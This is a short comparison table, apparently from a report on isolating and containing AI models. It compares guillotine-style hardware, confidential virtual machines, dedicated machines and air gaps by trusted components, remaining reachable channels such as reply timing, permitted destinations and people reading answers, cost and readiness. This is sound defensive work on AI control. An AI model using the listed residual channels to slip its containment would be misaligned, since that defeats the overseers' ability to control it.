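| Guillotine-style design | Special processors, a new hypervisor, the detector, physical safeguards and most of the administrators | Code that reads requests, the timing of replies, permitted destinations | High, mainly because of the new processor | No, although operators can approximate parts of it |
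| Confidential virtual machine | The processor and its firmware, plus the hypervisor that limits the guest | Much the same as an ordinary virtual machine, with a monitor on the host unable to see inside | Low to moderate | Yes, but Airlock's paired version is a prototype |
| Dedicated machine | The machine's firmware and the network equipment around it | Everything the network allows the machine to reach | Low for a model that fills a server, high for many small sandboxes | Yes |
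| Air gap | The building, the staff and the disks they carry across | Other machines inside the gap, people who read the answers, slow physical channels | Moderate for one laboratory machine, very high for a large cluster | Yes, but SL5 facilities for AI appear to be still at the design stage |
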